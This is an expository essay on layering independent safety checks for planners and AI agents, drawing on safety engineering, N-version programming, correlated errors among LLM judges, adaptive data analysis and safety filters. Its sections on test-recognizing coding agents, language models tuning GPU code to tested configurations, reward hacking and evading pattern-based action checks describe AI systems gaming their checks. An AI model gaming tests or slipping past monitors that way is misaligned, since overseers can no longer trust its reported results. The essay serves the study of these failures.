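A Honeywell operating system of the time suspended its memory checks whenever its supervisor program ran on a user's behalf. The system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely. A safety check on finished plans has similar weaknesses if the planner can change the check's settings, if urgent plans skip the check, or if the check is a neural network too large to analyze.

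Anderson also warned that security added to an existing system would probably fail. A check outside the planner therefore has to be part of the original design. Otherwise the planner may be able to reach the motors without going through the check.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned this experience into general principles. *Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object, and being skeptical of proposals to save time by reusing an earlier result. *Separation of privilege* means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or deception is enough. They also explain that protection mechanisms need to be simple because a mistake that opens an unwanted path goes unnoticed in normal use, when users aren't trying to exploit it. A planner that searches thousands of plans for the best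 score is more likely to find such a path.

The *Simplex architecture* applies similar ideas to control systems. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct.

1. The fast program rearranges the list. It has no way to add, delete or change items.
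2. A simple checker goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order.
3. If the order is wrong, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The final list is always in order, no matter how many mistakes the fast program contains. In a vehicle or aircraft, there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct, so the Simplex architecture tests whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command leads to. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main controller is meant to keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller can handle. The simpler one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years.

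These designs rely on one part that engineers can verify, so they do not need two checks that fail at different times. But, as with a verified barrier, the proof covers only the property that the engineers wrote down.

### When failure rates multiply

Most checks on driving plans or AI systems are too complicated to verify completely, so designers combine several imperfect ones. Chemical plants do this systematically. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, treats these systems as one of several protection layers.

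Suppose a control system lets a tank overfill once in ten years. An operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and an automatic shutoff fails one time in 100. Multiplying these gives one overflow in 10,000 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that each layer is as likely to work when the others have failed as at any other time. If the control system, alarm and shutoff all read the same level sensor, and that sensor sticks once in 100 years on average, the tank overflows at least that often. Engineers therefore look for shared sensors, valves and power supplies before they count a layer as independent.

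A failure that disables several layers at once is a *common-cause failure*. The standard correction uses the *beta factor*, β, which is the share of one layer's failures whose cause also disables the others. If two layers each fail with probability p, then approximately:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1% and β = 0, both layers fail together one time in 10,000. With β = 5%, they fail together about one time in 1,700, and most of that risk comes from the shared cause. Adding a third layer of the same kind would reduce the risk only to about one in 2,000, compared with one in a million if all three were independent. Keeping two layers and halving β to 2.5% would reduce the risk more, to about one in 2,900.

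### Two checks on one speed limit

The vehicle that always drives at its check's limit is unsafe half the time. Suppose a second check, B, estimates the same true limit of 6.0 units. Its error has the same distribution as the first check's error but is independent of it.

If B inspects the finished plan, the planner proposes the highest speed that check A allows, and B accepts it only if its own limit is at least as high, which happens half the time. An unsafe plan runs if A's limit is above 6.0 and B's is higher still. Both limits are above 6.0 one time in four, and B's is higher in half of those cases, so an unsafe plan runs one time in eight.

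If both checks are inside the search, the planner drives at the lower of the two limits. Every plan runs, and one in four is unsafe.

With the outside check, one in eight plans is both unsafe and carried out, instead of one in four, because the check stops half of all plans. Among the plans that the vehicle carries out, one in four is unsafe in both designs. The speeds of those plans also follow the same distribution in both designs, because a plan passes the outside check only when A's limit is the lower one.

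The benefit of the outside check is therefore that it blocks some plans and makes the disagreement between the checks visible. Blocking a plan helps only if the fallback is safe, and stopping on a highway may not be. Seeing the disagreement helps because engineers can investigate it. With errors of 0.5 units (one standard deviation), the two limits differ by about 0.7 units, so engineers who believed that both checks were accurate to within 0.1 would soon learn that they were wrong. A planner with both checks inside could record the same difference, but the vehicle would keep driving and nobody would have a particular reason to look at the record.

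If the two errors have correlation r, the share of executed plans that are unsafe is:

1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π)

This rises from 25% when r = 0 to about 33% when r = 0.5, about 40% when r = 0.8, and 50% when r = 1, where the second check adds nothing. Correlation also makes the errors harder to notice. At r = 0.8, the two limits differ by only about 0.3 units, although each is as inaccurate as before.

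Adding a margin considerably changes how much the second check helps. The table shows the share of executed plans that are unsafe when the planner stays a given margin below every limit it uses and an outside check requires the same margin.

| Margin | One check | Two checks, independent errors | Two checks, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| 1.0 unit | 2.3% | 0.05% | 1.0% |

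Without a margin, a second independent check only halves the risk. With a margin of 1.0, it reduces the risk by a factor of about 44, because both errors have to be unusually large at once. Correlation between the errors makes the risk about 1.6 times higher without a margin and nearly 20 times higher with one.

The example leaves out the choice among many plans. Suppose there are ten routes, and both checks make a separate error on each. If both checks are inside the search, the planner can look for a route where both limits are too high, and it finds one with probability 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, or 94%. If B is outside, the planner takes the route with A's highest limit. B accepts that plan only if its own limit for the route exceeds all ten of A's, and the chance of that is one in 11. About 9% of runs are then unsafe, if the vehicle does not try another plan after a rejection. But B has to make an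 even larger error than A to accept a plan, so over 99% of accepted plans are unsafe. The outside check prevents most of the harm here, but almost entirely by stopping the vehicle.

The two checks in the example also measure the same quantity. In practice, the second check might measure something else, such as whether the vehicle could stop before the nearest obstacle. It could then reject a plan that is dangerous for a reason the first check does not cover, even if the plan passes the first check by a wide margin.

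### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known experiment on how often separately built checks make the same mistakes concerns *N-version programming*. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Predictions of the method's reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After the programs passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them on one million random inputs and compared the results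 with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code.

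The published counts also show how much a second program would have helped. A randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with about 0.4 if failures had been independent. The average program failed on 702 inputs in a million, so the second program would have been right about 98% of the time when the first was wrong. This corresponds to a beta factor of about 2%. A typical pair probably shared more of its failures than that, because one program accounted for half of all failures and mostly failed alone. Even so, a second program would have been very useful, although assuming independence would have underestimated joint failures by a factor of more than 30.

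All the shared faults involved programs from both universities, so the students had not simply learned the same bad habits from one teacher. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not true at limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form an angle and still lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Two separate safety checks could likewise both fail on an unusual plan because it is hard to judge.

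Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's inventors, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the students who took part had worked without a rigorous development process, that the problem was too small, and that the testing was inadequate. They also said that their own experiments at UCLA had found few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA experiments had not tested independence statistically, either. Counting identical faults is not enough to test it, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. One of the critics had taken part in a NASA study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*,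 which tested independence and also rejected it.

The reply is convincing about independence, and Knight and Leveson claimed to have tested only that. They did not conclude that redundancy is useless. Voting among three of their programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. Based on their counts, the rate would have been about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently.

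That gap matters most where the required failure rate is extremely low. US aviation rules call for critical systems to fail at most about once in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level. An engineer who multiplies two higher failure rates to claim such a low one is therefore assuming an independence that nobody can test.

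### AI programs and AI judges

Coding agents have made it easy to write many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 AI-written programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, and the two can differ.

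Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. Those 419 failures probably come from the shared mistake, since a vote cannot correct a mistake that at least two of the three programs make.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 language models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

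A safety check judges somebody else's proposal, which is a different task from writing a program. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) directly tested checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
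|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second AI judge missed half of the actions that the first missed. The text patterns missed about 12% of the actions that the judge missed, close to their overall miss rate of 13.4%, so the two kinds of check were nearly independent. Yang cannot say how much of the judges' shared misses came from similar reasoning and how much from some actions being hard for any judge.

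A check's accuracy on its own did not predict how much it added to the other checks. An extra set of patterns for cloud computing reduced the pattern check's own miss rate by a fifth, under a stricter definition of a miss. But the extra patterns caught no action that a group of three AI judges had missed.

Nobody in Yang's study adapted the actions to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them, and an optimizer might find one too if its search includes the patterns. The patterns and judges are therefore nearly independent on ordinary actions but may not be on actions selected to pass the checks, much as a conformal margin can cover random plans but not the plan that is chosen. Even without an attacker, the patterns missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a collection from areas they were not written for.

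Choosing a second judge from another company does not reliably prevent the two judges from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among models from the same developer and among the most accurate models. If this pattern continues, better judges will make fewer mistakes but have a larger fraction of them in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring the correlation, and measuring it again after every model update. It also notes that adding checkers cannot correct a flawed specification that they all share.

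### Cars that recognized the test

The Volkswagen emissions case shows what a second test can find when the designer has optimized for the first. US regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a published schedule of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized the test from signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure. It ran the full emissions controls during the test and reduced them on the road.

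The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that about 482,000 cars in the United States were affected. They emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In January 2017, the company agreed to plead guilty to US criminal charges and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

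The evidence came from a different kind of measurement, made on ordinary roads with portable equipment. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published results from three diesel cars they had tested this way. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. The BMW's result makes it unlikely that road driving alone explains the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

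The laboratory instruments were accurate, so a second laboratory running the same schedule would have approved the cars too. The road test revealed the problem because it lacked the features the software used to recognize a test. Some coding agents in Zhong and colleagues' benchmark similarly wrote code that recognized particular test inputs. But Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, so we can't infer from this case how often an automated optimizer would find such a trick by itself.

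### Pressure on every layer at once

Layers that are independent when installed can become less so over time. Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, describes how organizations drift toward the limits of safe operation as managers try to cut costs and workers try to save effort. This happens through many small changes in everyday practice, without anyone deciding to take a large risk.

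Several layers of protection can make this drift harder to notice. When someone disables one layer, the others usually prevent an accident, so the change seems harmless. Someone elsewhere may then weaken another layer for equally sensible local reasons. When toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the storage tank's refrigeration was off, the flare tower was disconnected and the gas scrubber was on standby. Multiplying the three systems' normal failure rates would have missed their common cause, which was how the plant was run.

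Rasmussen's evidence comes mainly from major accidents, where drift is easy to see in hindsight. It does not show how often organizations under the same pressure keep their protections intact. But the mechanism is plausible, and an outside check that rarely rejects anything is an obvious place to save money.

He also doubted that wider margins would be enough, because people under pressure tend to use them up, as an optimizer uses up slack. He recommended making the limits visible to the people who work near them. An outside check can help if engineers record which plans it rejects and how far each one was over the limit. They stop getting that record if they move the check inside the planner and keep no outside check.

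## Does a separate check keep its value when the planner can try again?

An outside check protects the speeding vehicle partly because a rejection sends the vehicle to its fallback. Many real systems let the planner submit another plan instead. A coding agent revises its program until the tests pass, and a driving planner looks for another path when one fails a collision test. When a planner resubmits until something passes, the outside check guides its search, so the check is no longer independent, even if it shares no model, data or code with the planner.

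### What retries do to the numbers

Suppose a check wrongly passes 1% of unsafe plans, and its errors are independent across attempts. A planner that submits 100 unsafe plans then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To keep that chance at 1%, the check could wrongly pass only about one unsafe plan in 10,000.

In the speed example with two checks, suppose whenever the outside check B rejects check A's limit, the planner lowers the speed slightly and tries again until B accepts. The planner ends at the lower of the two limits, as if the designer had built both checks in. An unsafe plan now runs one time in four, compared with one in eight when a rejection stopped the vehicle.

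With ten routes the difference is larger. When the planner had only one try, at the route with A's highest limit, an unsafe plan ran about 9% of the time. Suppose it now continues down the list, proposing A's limit for each route. An unsafe plan runs if, on any route, A's limit is above 6.0 and B's is higher still. The chance of that is one in eight per route, which gives 74% for ten routes (1 − (7/8)¹⁰). If the planner can also lower its speed on each route, the chance rises to 94%, the same as in the design with both checks built in.

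### Why a late acceptance means less

Retrying does much less harm if most of the planner's proposals are safe. Let p be the share of proposals that are safe, τ the share of safe proposals that the check accepts, and f the share of unsafe proposals that it accepts. Each attempt then produces an accepted safe plan with probability a = τp, and an accepted plan of either kind with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability that a system with N independent attempts ends up with a correct answer, or here a safe plan:

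(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

More attempts raise the second factor, the chance that the check accepts at least one plan. They don't change a/s, the share of accepted plans that are safe. If the check accepts every safe plan and 1% of unsafe ones, that share is 99% when half the proposed plans are safe, 92% when a tenth are, and 50% when one in 100 is.

But p varies between situations, and repeated rejections suggest that it is low. Suppose that 90% of the planner's proposals are safe in ordinary situations, but that in 5% of situations none are. With the same check, a plan accepted on the first attempt is unsafe about 0.2% of the time. This rises to 37% for a plan accepted on the fourth attempt and 98% for one accepted on the sixth. By then the planner has found an accepted plan in nearly all the ordinary situations, so those that remain are mostly ones where none of its proposals are safe.

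In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They accepted programs that passed the standard tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether those programs were correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts allowed, because the models solved the easy tasks early and the hard ones remained.

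The study also scored each correct program as +1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models plotted, even though extra attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. The models came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, which are now old. Stronger models in the study had fewer wrong programs among those that passed, so current models could probably make more attempts on tasks this easy before the penalties outweighed the gains.

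### Errors that change and errors that stay

Some checks can give different verdicts on the same plan, for example because of sensor noise or because the judge is a language model. A planner can get an unsafe plan past such a check by submitting it repeatedly. The system can prevent this by storing and reusing the first verdict on each plan, but the planner could still make a trivial change to the plan to get a new verdict.

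If the check makes the same errors every time, resubmitting a rejected plan achieves nothing, and close variants will often fail too. The planner has to find a plan that the check wrongly approves, but once it has found one, that plan will pass every time.

Errors by AI judges seem to be partly systematic. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight judges. A majority vote among the judges can therefore make things worse, if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

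The effect of retries also depends on whether the planner learns from the verdicts. If it starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, a wrong acceptance affects only one plan. If developers train it on the verdicts, it learns from attempts across all tasks and can come to produce one type of wrongly accepted plan repeatedly, as in reward hacking. Engineers who adjust a planner after each rejection create the same feedback loop, but it runs more slowly.

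### How a test set wears out

Statisticians have studied this problem for test data, in a field called *adaptive data analysis*. An analyst usually sets aside part of the data, called a *holdout set*, to test a model built from the rest. The test is valid because the model doesn't depend on the holdout set. But if the analyst uses the result to choose the next model, that model depends on the holdout set, and testing it on the same data can be misleading.

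Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, demonstrated it with data that contained nothing to learn:

1. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no model could predict the labels with a true accuracy above 50%.
2. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a small threshold in both.
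3. The analyst combined the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations into a simple classifier.
4. The analyst measured the classifier's accuracy on the holdout set.

Accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes should pass step 2 by luck. Each has only a tiny accidental correlation with the holdout labels, but the selection makes these correlations point in the same direction, so they add up to an advantage that disappears on fresh data.

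### Limiting what each answer reveals

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called *Thresholdout*, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set:

1. The analyst asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy.
2. Thresholdout calculates it on both the training set and the holdout set.
3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus some random noise, it returns the training value. The analyst could already calculate that value, so the only new information is that the two sets roughly agree.
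4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout value with noise added, and subtracts one from a budget B.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics about a group while revealing very little about any one member. Here it keeps the analyst from learning quirks of individual holdout examples.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and the accuracy it returned was off by at most about 0.04. When 20 attributes had a weak but real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. These runs used less noise than the proof requires.

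The proof covers m questions, each chosen in light of earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the budget runs out, if the size of the holdout set is at least a constant times:

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so it can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set. The number of failed validations matters much more, because it can grow only about as fast as the square of the holdout size. That is plenty for an analyst who is usually right, but a planner that pushes against a limit fails often. In the speed example, B rejects half of all first proposals.

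Thresholdout also protects only against accidents in the holdout sample, not against hazards that the test data leave out.

A simpler argument from the companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), shows why it matters whether a rejection comes with a reason. Suppose that any plan chosen without knowledge of the check's errors has at most a 1% chance of being unsafe and passing. If the planner is told only "rejected" until a plan passes, it could have written its list of attempts in advance, so the risk over three attempts is at most 3%. If each rejection instead comes with one of eight reasons, the second attempt could be any of eight plans and the third any of 64. That makes 73 possible plans, including the first, so the guaranteed limit on the risk rises to 73%.

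That limit is a worst case. A reason like "too close to the cyclist" usually describes a real danger, so it helps the planner find a plan that is actually safe. Reasons and scores do harm when they also reveal which dangers the check misses.

In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), three language models repeatedly revised programs for graphics processors, and after each revision they received the program's speed and correctness on every tested configuration. Nobody asked them to cheat. Of 53 programs that became faster on the tested configurations, 16 showed no real gain or failed on a configuration that Gallego withheld until the end. One program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the tested configurations but slightly slower on the withheld one, because the model had written a special fast path for the test.

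Two of the 16 had a harmless explanation, because the hardware had no speed left to gain. The other 14 were tuned to the test in some way, and two of them gave wrong results in the new configuration. Gallego did not run the same search with less feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this tuning came from the detailed scores.

### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

In practice, reused tests have often held up well, despite the risks the theory describes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but the order of the models stayed almost the same. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one, the opposite of what we would expect if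 researchers had mainly been tuning their models to quirks of the old test. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to harder images.

AI agents can test far more models than people can, but Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) found a similar result for them in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Agents searched for good models on eight datasets, some for hundreds of rounds, and the models' scores on the reused validation data stayed close to their scores on untouched data. Replacing the score with a single bit, "improved" or "not improved", did not make the final models worse.

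Bertran and colleagues think this is because successful strategies are simple. A fresh agent that received only a 32-token summary, and no validation data, came within 5% of the original result or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of a particular dataset. But when the agents could read the validation examples directly and were told to maximize the score "at all costs", 38 of 102 saved models scored over 10% better on the validation data than on untouched data. Some of those tests also used smaller or deliberately mislabeled datasets to make overfitting easier.

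These results are reassuring about large random test sets, which have few gaps for a general strategy to exploit. Gallego's tests covered only a handful of configurations, which a program could recognize. A safety check with a few systematic blind spots is more like Gallego's tests than like a test set of thousands of random photographs.

A benchmark can also rank models well even when many individual decisions based on it are wrong. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to a classifier for 200 rounds and tested them all on the same 2,000 examples. When the system kept the best-scoring change in each round, about 19% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement on fresh data, yet the final score was only 0.43 percentage points too high. These mistaken acceptances hardly matter to someone who wants a better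 classifier, but a safety check has to be right about each plan it accepts.

Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, returns only the decision to accept or reject, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible past decisions grows. It accepted no false improvements in 30 runs and achieved almost the same true gain as the simple method (7.02 points versus 7.04). A standard correction for the number of tests also accepted none, but gained only 2.35 points. That correction doesn't account for adaptive reuse, so the false improvements may have come mostly from chance over many tests.

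### Treating independence as a budget

Feedback from a check makes the check less independent of the planner, so designers should decide in advance how much feedback to allow. The simplest way is to limit the number of attempts. In the example where 5% of situations are hopeless, a planner with up to 100 attempts carries out an unsafe plan in about 3.3% of all situations. With only two attempts, this falls to 0.2%, and the planner still finds an acceptable plan in 99% of ordinary situations. Bansal and colleagues' driving system has such a limit, since it brakes after a second rejection.

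A planner with a limited number of attempts needs a fallback for when the last one fails, such as braking, handing over to a person, or leaving the task unfinished. Coding agents in Zhong and colleagues' study cheated much less when they could stop and ask for help.

Designers can also save a fresh check for the end. It should return no results to the planner, and the planner should not be able to guess its contents. Gallego accidentally described the final configuration in three task instructions, and some models wrote a special branch for that configuration and passed. When he removed the descriptions and repeated the search, those branches disappeared.

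Engineers can't give a vehicle a new check for every path it plans. But they can run a second check on recorded plans, keep its verdicts out of the planner's search and training data, and replace its test cases after using the results to change the planner.

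## When is planning inside the constraints the safer choice?

An outside check protects a system only if the system has something safe to do after a rejection. A car that brakes when its plan is rejected needs enough road to stop, and a planner that ignores safety may use up that road before the check rejects anything. Planning inside the constraints is safer in such cases because the planner can keep a safe fallback available from the start.

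### When a filter acts too late

A car approaches a stopped truck at 20 meters per second and can brake at 8 meters per second squared, so it needs 25 meters to stop. A filter tests each action by predicting the car's position 0.1 seconds later. The filter allows the car to keep its speed until the truck is less than 2 meters away, and by then no action can prevent a collision.

A barrier function avoids this problem if it takes stopping distance into account, but such functions are hard to find for complicated systems. Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, point out that ordinary barrier functions use only the current state and may therefore demand large, sudden corrections. For a robot arm working beside a person, they added a forecast of where the person's hand will move and a margin that grows when the forecast is uncertain.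 They report that, in tests on a real arm, their method was roughly ten times better than existing barrier methods at keeping the arm out of the space around the hand.

A filter can also leave a system safe but stuck. Suppose a robot's goal is directly behind a pillar, and its planner ignores the pillar and keeps commanding it to go straight ahead. The filter substitutes the allowed action closest to that command. At the pillar, that action is to stand still, since a sideways step would be even further from the command. A planner that accounts for the pillar plans a path around it.

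### Keeping a safe plan in reserve

*Model predictive control* (MPC) is a standard way to plan inside constraints. At each step, the controller plans several steps ahead but carries out only the first action. Looking ahead is not enough by itself. A controller that plans only one second ahead would start braking when the truck is 20 meters away, 5 meters too late.

Designers therefore require every plan to end in a *terminal safe set*, a set of states where a simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. For the car, one such state could be standing still off the road. If the controller has such a plan now, it will also have one at the next step, because it can follow the rest of the old plan and then stay in the safe set. This property is called *recursive feasibility*. Requiring plans to end in the safe set limits performance if the planning horizon is short, since a car that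 must always be able to stop within one second can't exceed 8 meters per second.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, used this idea to build a *predictive safety filter* for learning agents:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a plan that satisfies every limit, ends in the terminal safe set, and starts with an action as close as possible to the proposal.
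3. If it finds one, the system carries out the first action, and the rest of the plan becomes the backup.
4. If it finds none, it searches for a plan one step shorter. The backup is such a plan, so this search succeeds if the model is accurate.
5. If the full-length search keeps failing, the plans get shorter until the system reaches the terminal safe set, where the simple controller takes over.

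The filter is outside the agent, but it makes its decisions by planning inside the constraints.

With an imperfect model, the system ends up near the predicted state instead of exactly at it, and the backup might no longer work. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits more for later steps, where errors have had more time to build up. In their experiment, the tightening grows from 2% one step ahead to about 38% at the end of a 20-step plan. They prove that any amount of tightening is enough if the model's error is small enough, and they suggest using simulations to find out how small the error must be.

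In the experiment, an agent had to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging down (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) while staying between −60 and 185 degrees. The terminal safe set consisted of slow swings within 30 degrees of the bottom, so the filter allowed an upward swing only if the pendulum could return there. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds of experience, the agent got the pendulum upright without breaking a limit. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits. The filter intervened less as the model improved. This was one demonstration on a system with only two state variables, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it fails.

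A learned model can also undermine recursive feasibility. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) favors planning ahead over correcting one action at a time, but leaves the proof of recursive feasibility to later work. The usual proof requires that new measurements never increase uncertainty in any direction, and learning does not ensure this.

If a disturbance pushes the system into a state with no safe plan, a strict planner cannot produce a plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) lets plans exceed the limits by adjustable amounts, called slack values, and finds values for which a plan exists. The system then has a plan from every state, but some of those plans are unsafe for a while.

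### Several models instead of one

Planning inside the constraints still favors unsafe plans that the check mistakenly accepts. Robust optimization, reliability-based design and calibration on returned decisions reduce this risk. A designer can also use a *pessimistic ensemble*, a set of separately trained models that allows a plan only if every model accepts it.

In the speed example, suppose five models estimate the 6.0-unit limit with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 units, and the planner drives at the lowest estimate. Its plan is unsafe only if all five estimates are too high, which happens 3% of the time, compared with 50% for a single model. The vehicle drives 0.58 units slower on average than it would with one model.

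Models trained on similar data tend to make similar errors. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the plan is unsafe 17% of the time. Choosing among many plans also reduces the benefit of using several models. With ten routes and independent errors, there is a 27% chance that all five models are too optimistic about at least one route, but with only one model this is almost certain.

Averaging the five independent estimates and then subtracting 0.58 units can be better than requiring every model to accept the plan. It reduces speed by the same amount, but the plan is unsafe only 0.5% of the time. Requiring every model to accept makes more sense when a single model may predict a hazard that the others miss, since averaging would dilute its prediction.

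Both approaches have supporting evidence. In Thind and colleagues' comparison, W-MICL, which requires enough of its models to agree, returned fewer unsafe plans than C-MICL at its published setting on all three plants. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites work in which averaging the parameters of several reward models reduced reward hacking on held-out tests.

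### Staying close to what is known

Another way to protect the check is to keep plans where its model has enough data. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter plans only through states and actions where the model's predicted error is small, and this region grows as more data comes in from the pendulum. This slows exploration, and the method relies on the model's uncertainty estimates being accurate. Some risk also remains when plans are kept close to the data, as Thind and colleagues found when they allowed only mixtures of training plans.

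Developers of language models and other learned policies usually penalize distance from a familiar *base policy*, often measured by the KL divergence. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a different remedy for reward hacking, objects that this distance is unrelated to risk and that the penalty is hard to tune. A small change in behavior can be more dangerous than a large one.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) identifies a further problem when the base policy only imitates a trusted person. Suppose the person would never take a certain action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A new policy that always takes that action has a KL divergence of only log 1,000, or about 6.9, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person.

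A stricter measure of distance helps with rare actions, though it can't correct the imitator's mistake. One method cited in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking* uses the chi-squared divergence, which would be 999 in the same example.

Developers can also make selection less precise by adding random noise to it. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) compares ordinary best-of-n sampling with a noisy version. As n grows, the ordinary version's answer eventually scores higher on the proxy reward than nearly every answer from the original model, but the average amount by which the proxy overrates the chosen answer grows without limit. With noise on the same scale as the proxy's errors, the chosen answer outscores one from the original model at most 76% of the time, but the average error never exceeds one standard deviation. The proof assumes normally distributed errors.

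### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that limits the damage from hazards the score leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

Her *quantilizer* doesn't look for the best plan. It starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as the plans that careful people would make, and ranks them by score. It then draws a plan at random from the top fraction q, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines formally. If q is 1%, each plan in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as before, and every other plan has a probability of zero. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so for any harm that is never negative:

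expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

If the trusted plans have an expected harm of 0.0001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01. It reaches that bound only if all the harm is in the top 1% of plans by score. If harm is unrelated to the score, expected harm stays at 0.0001. The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful.

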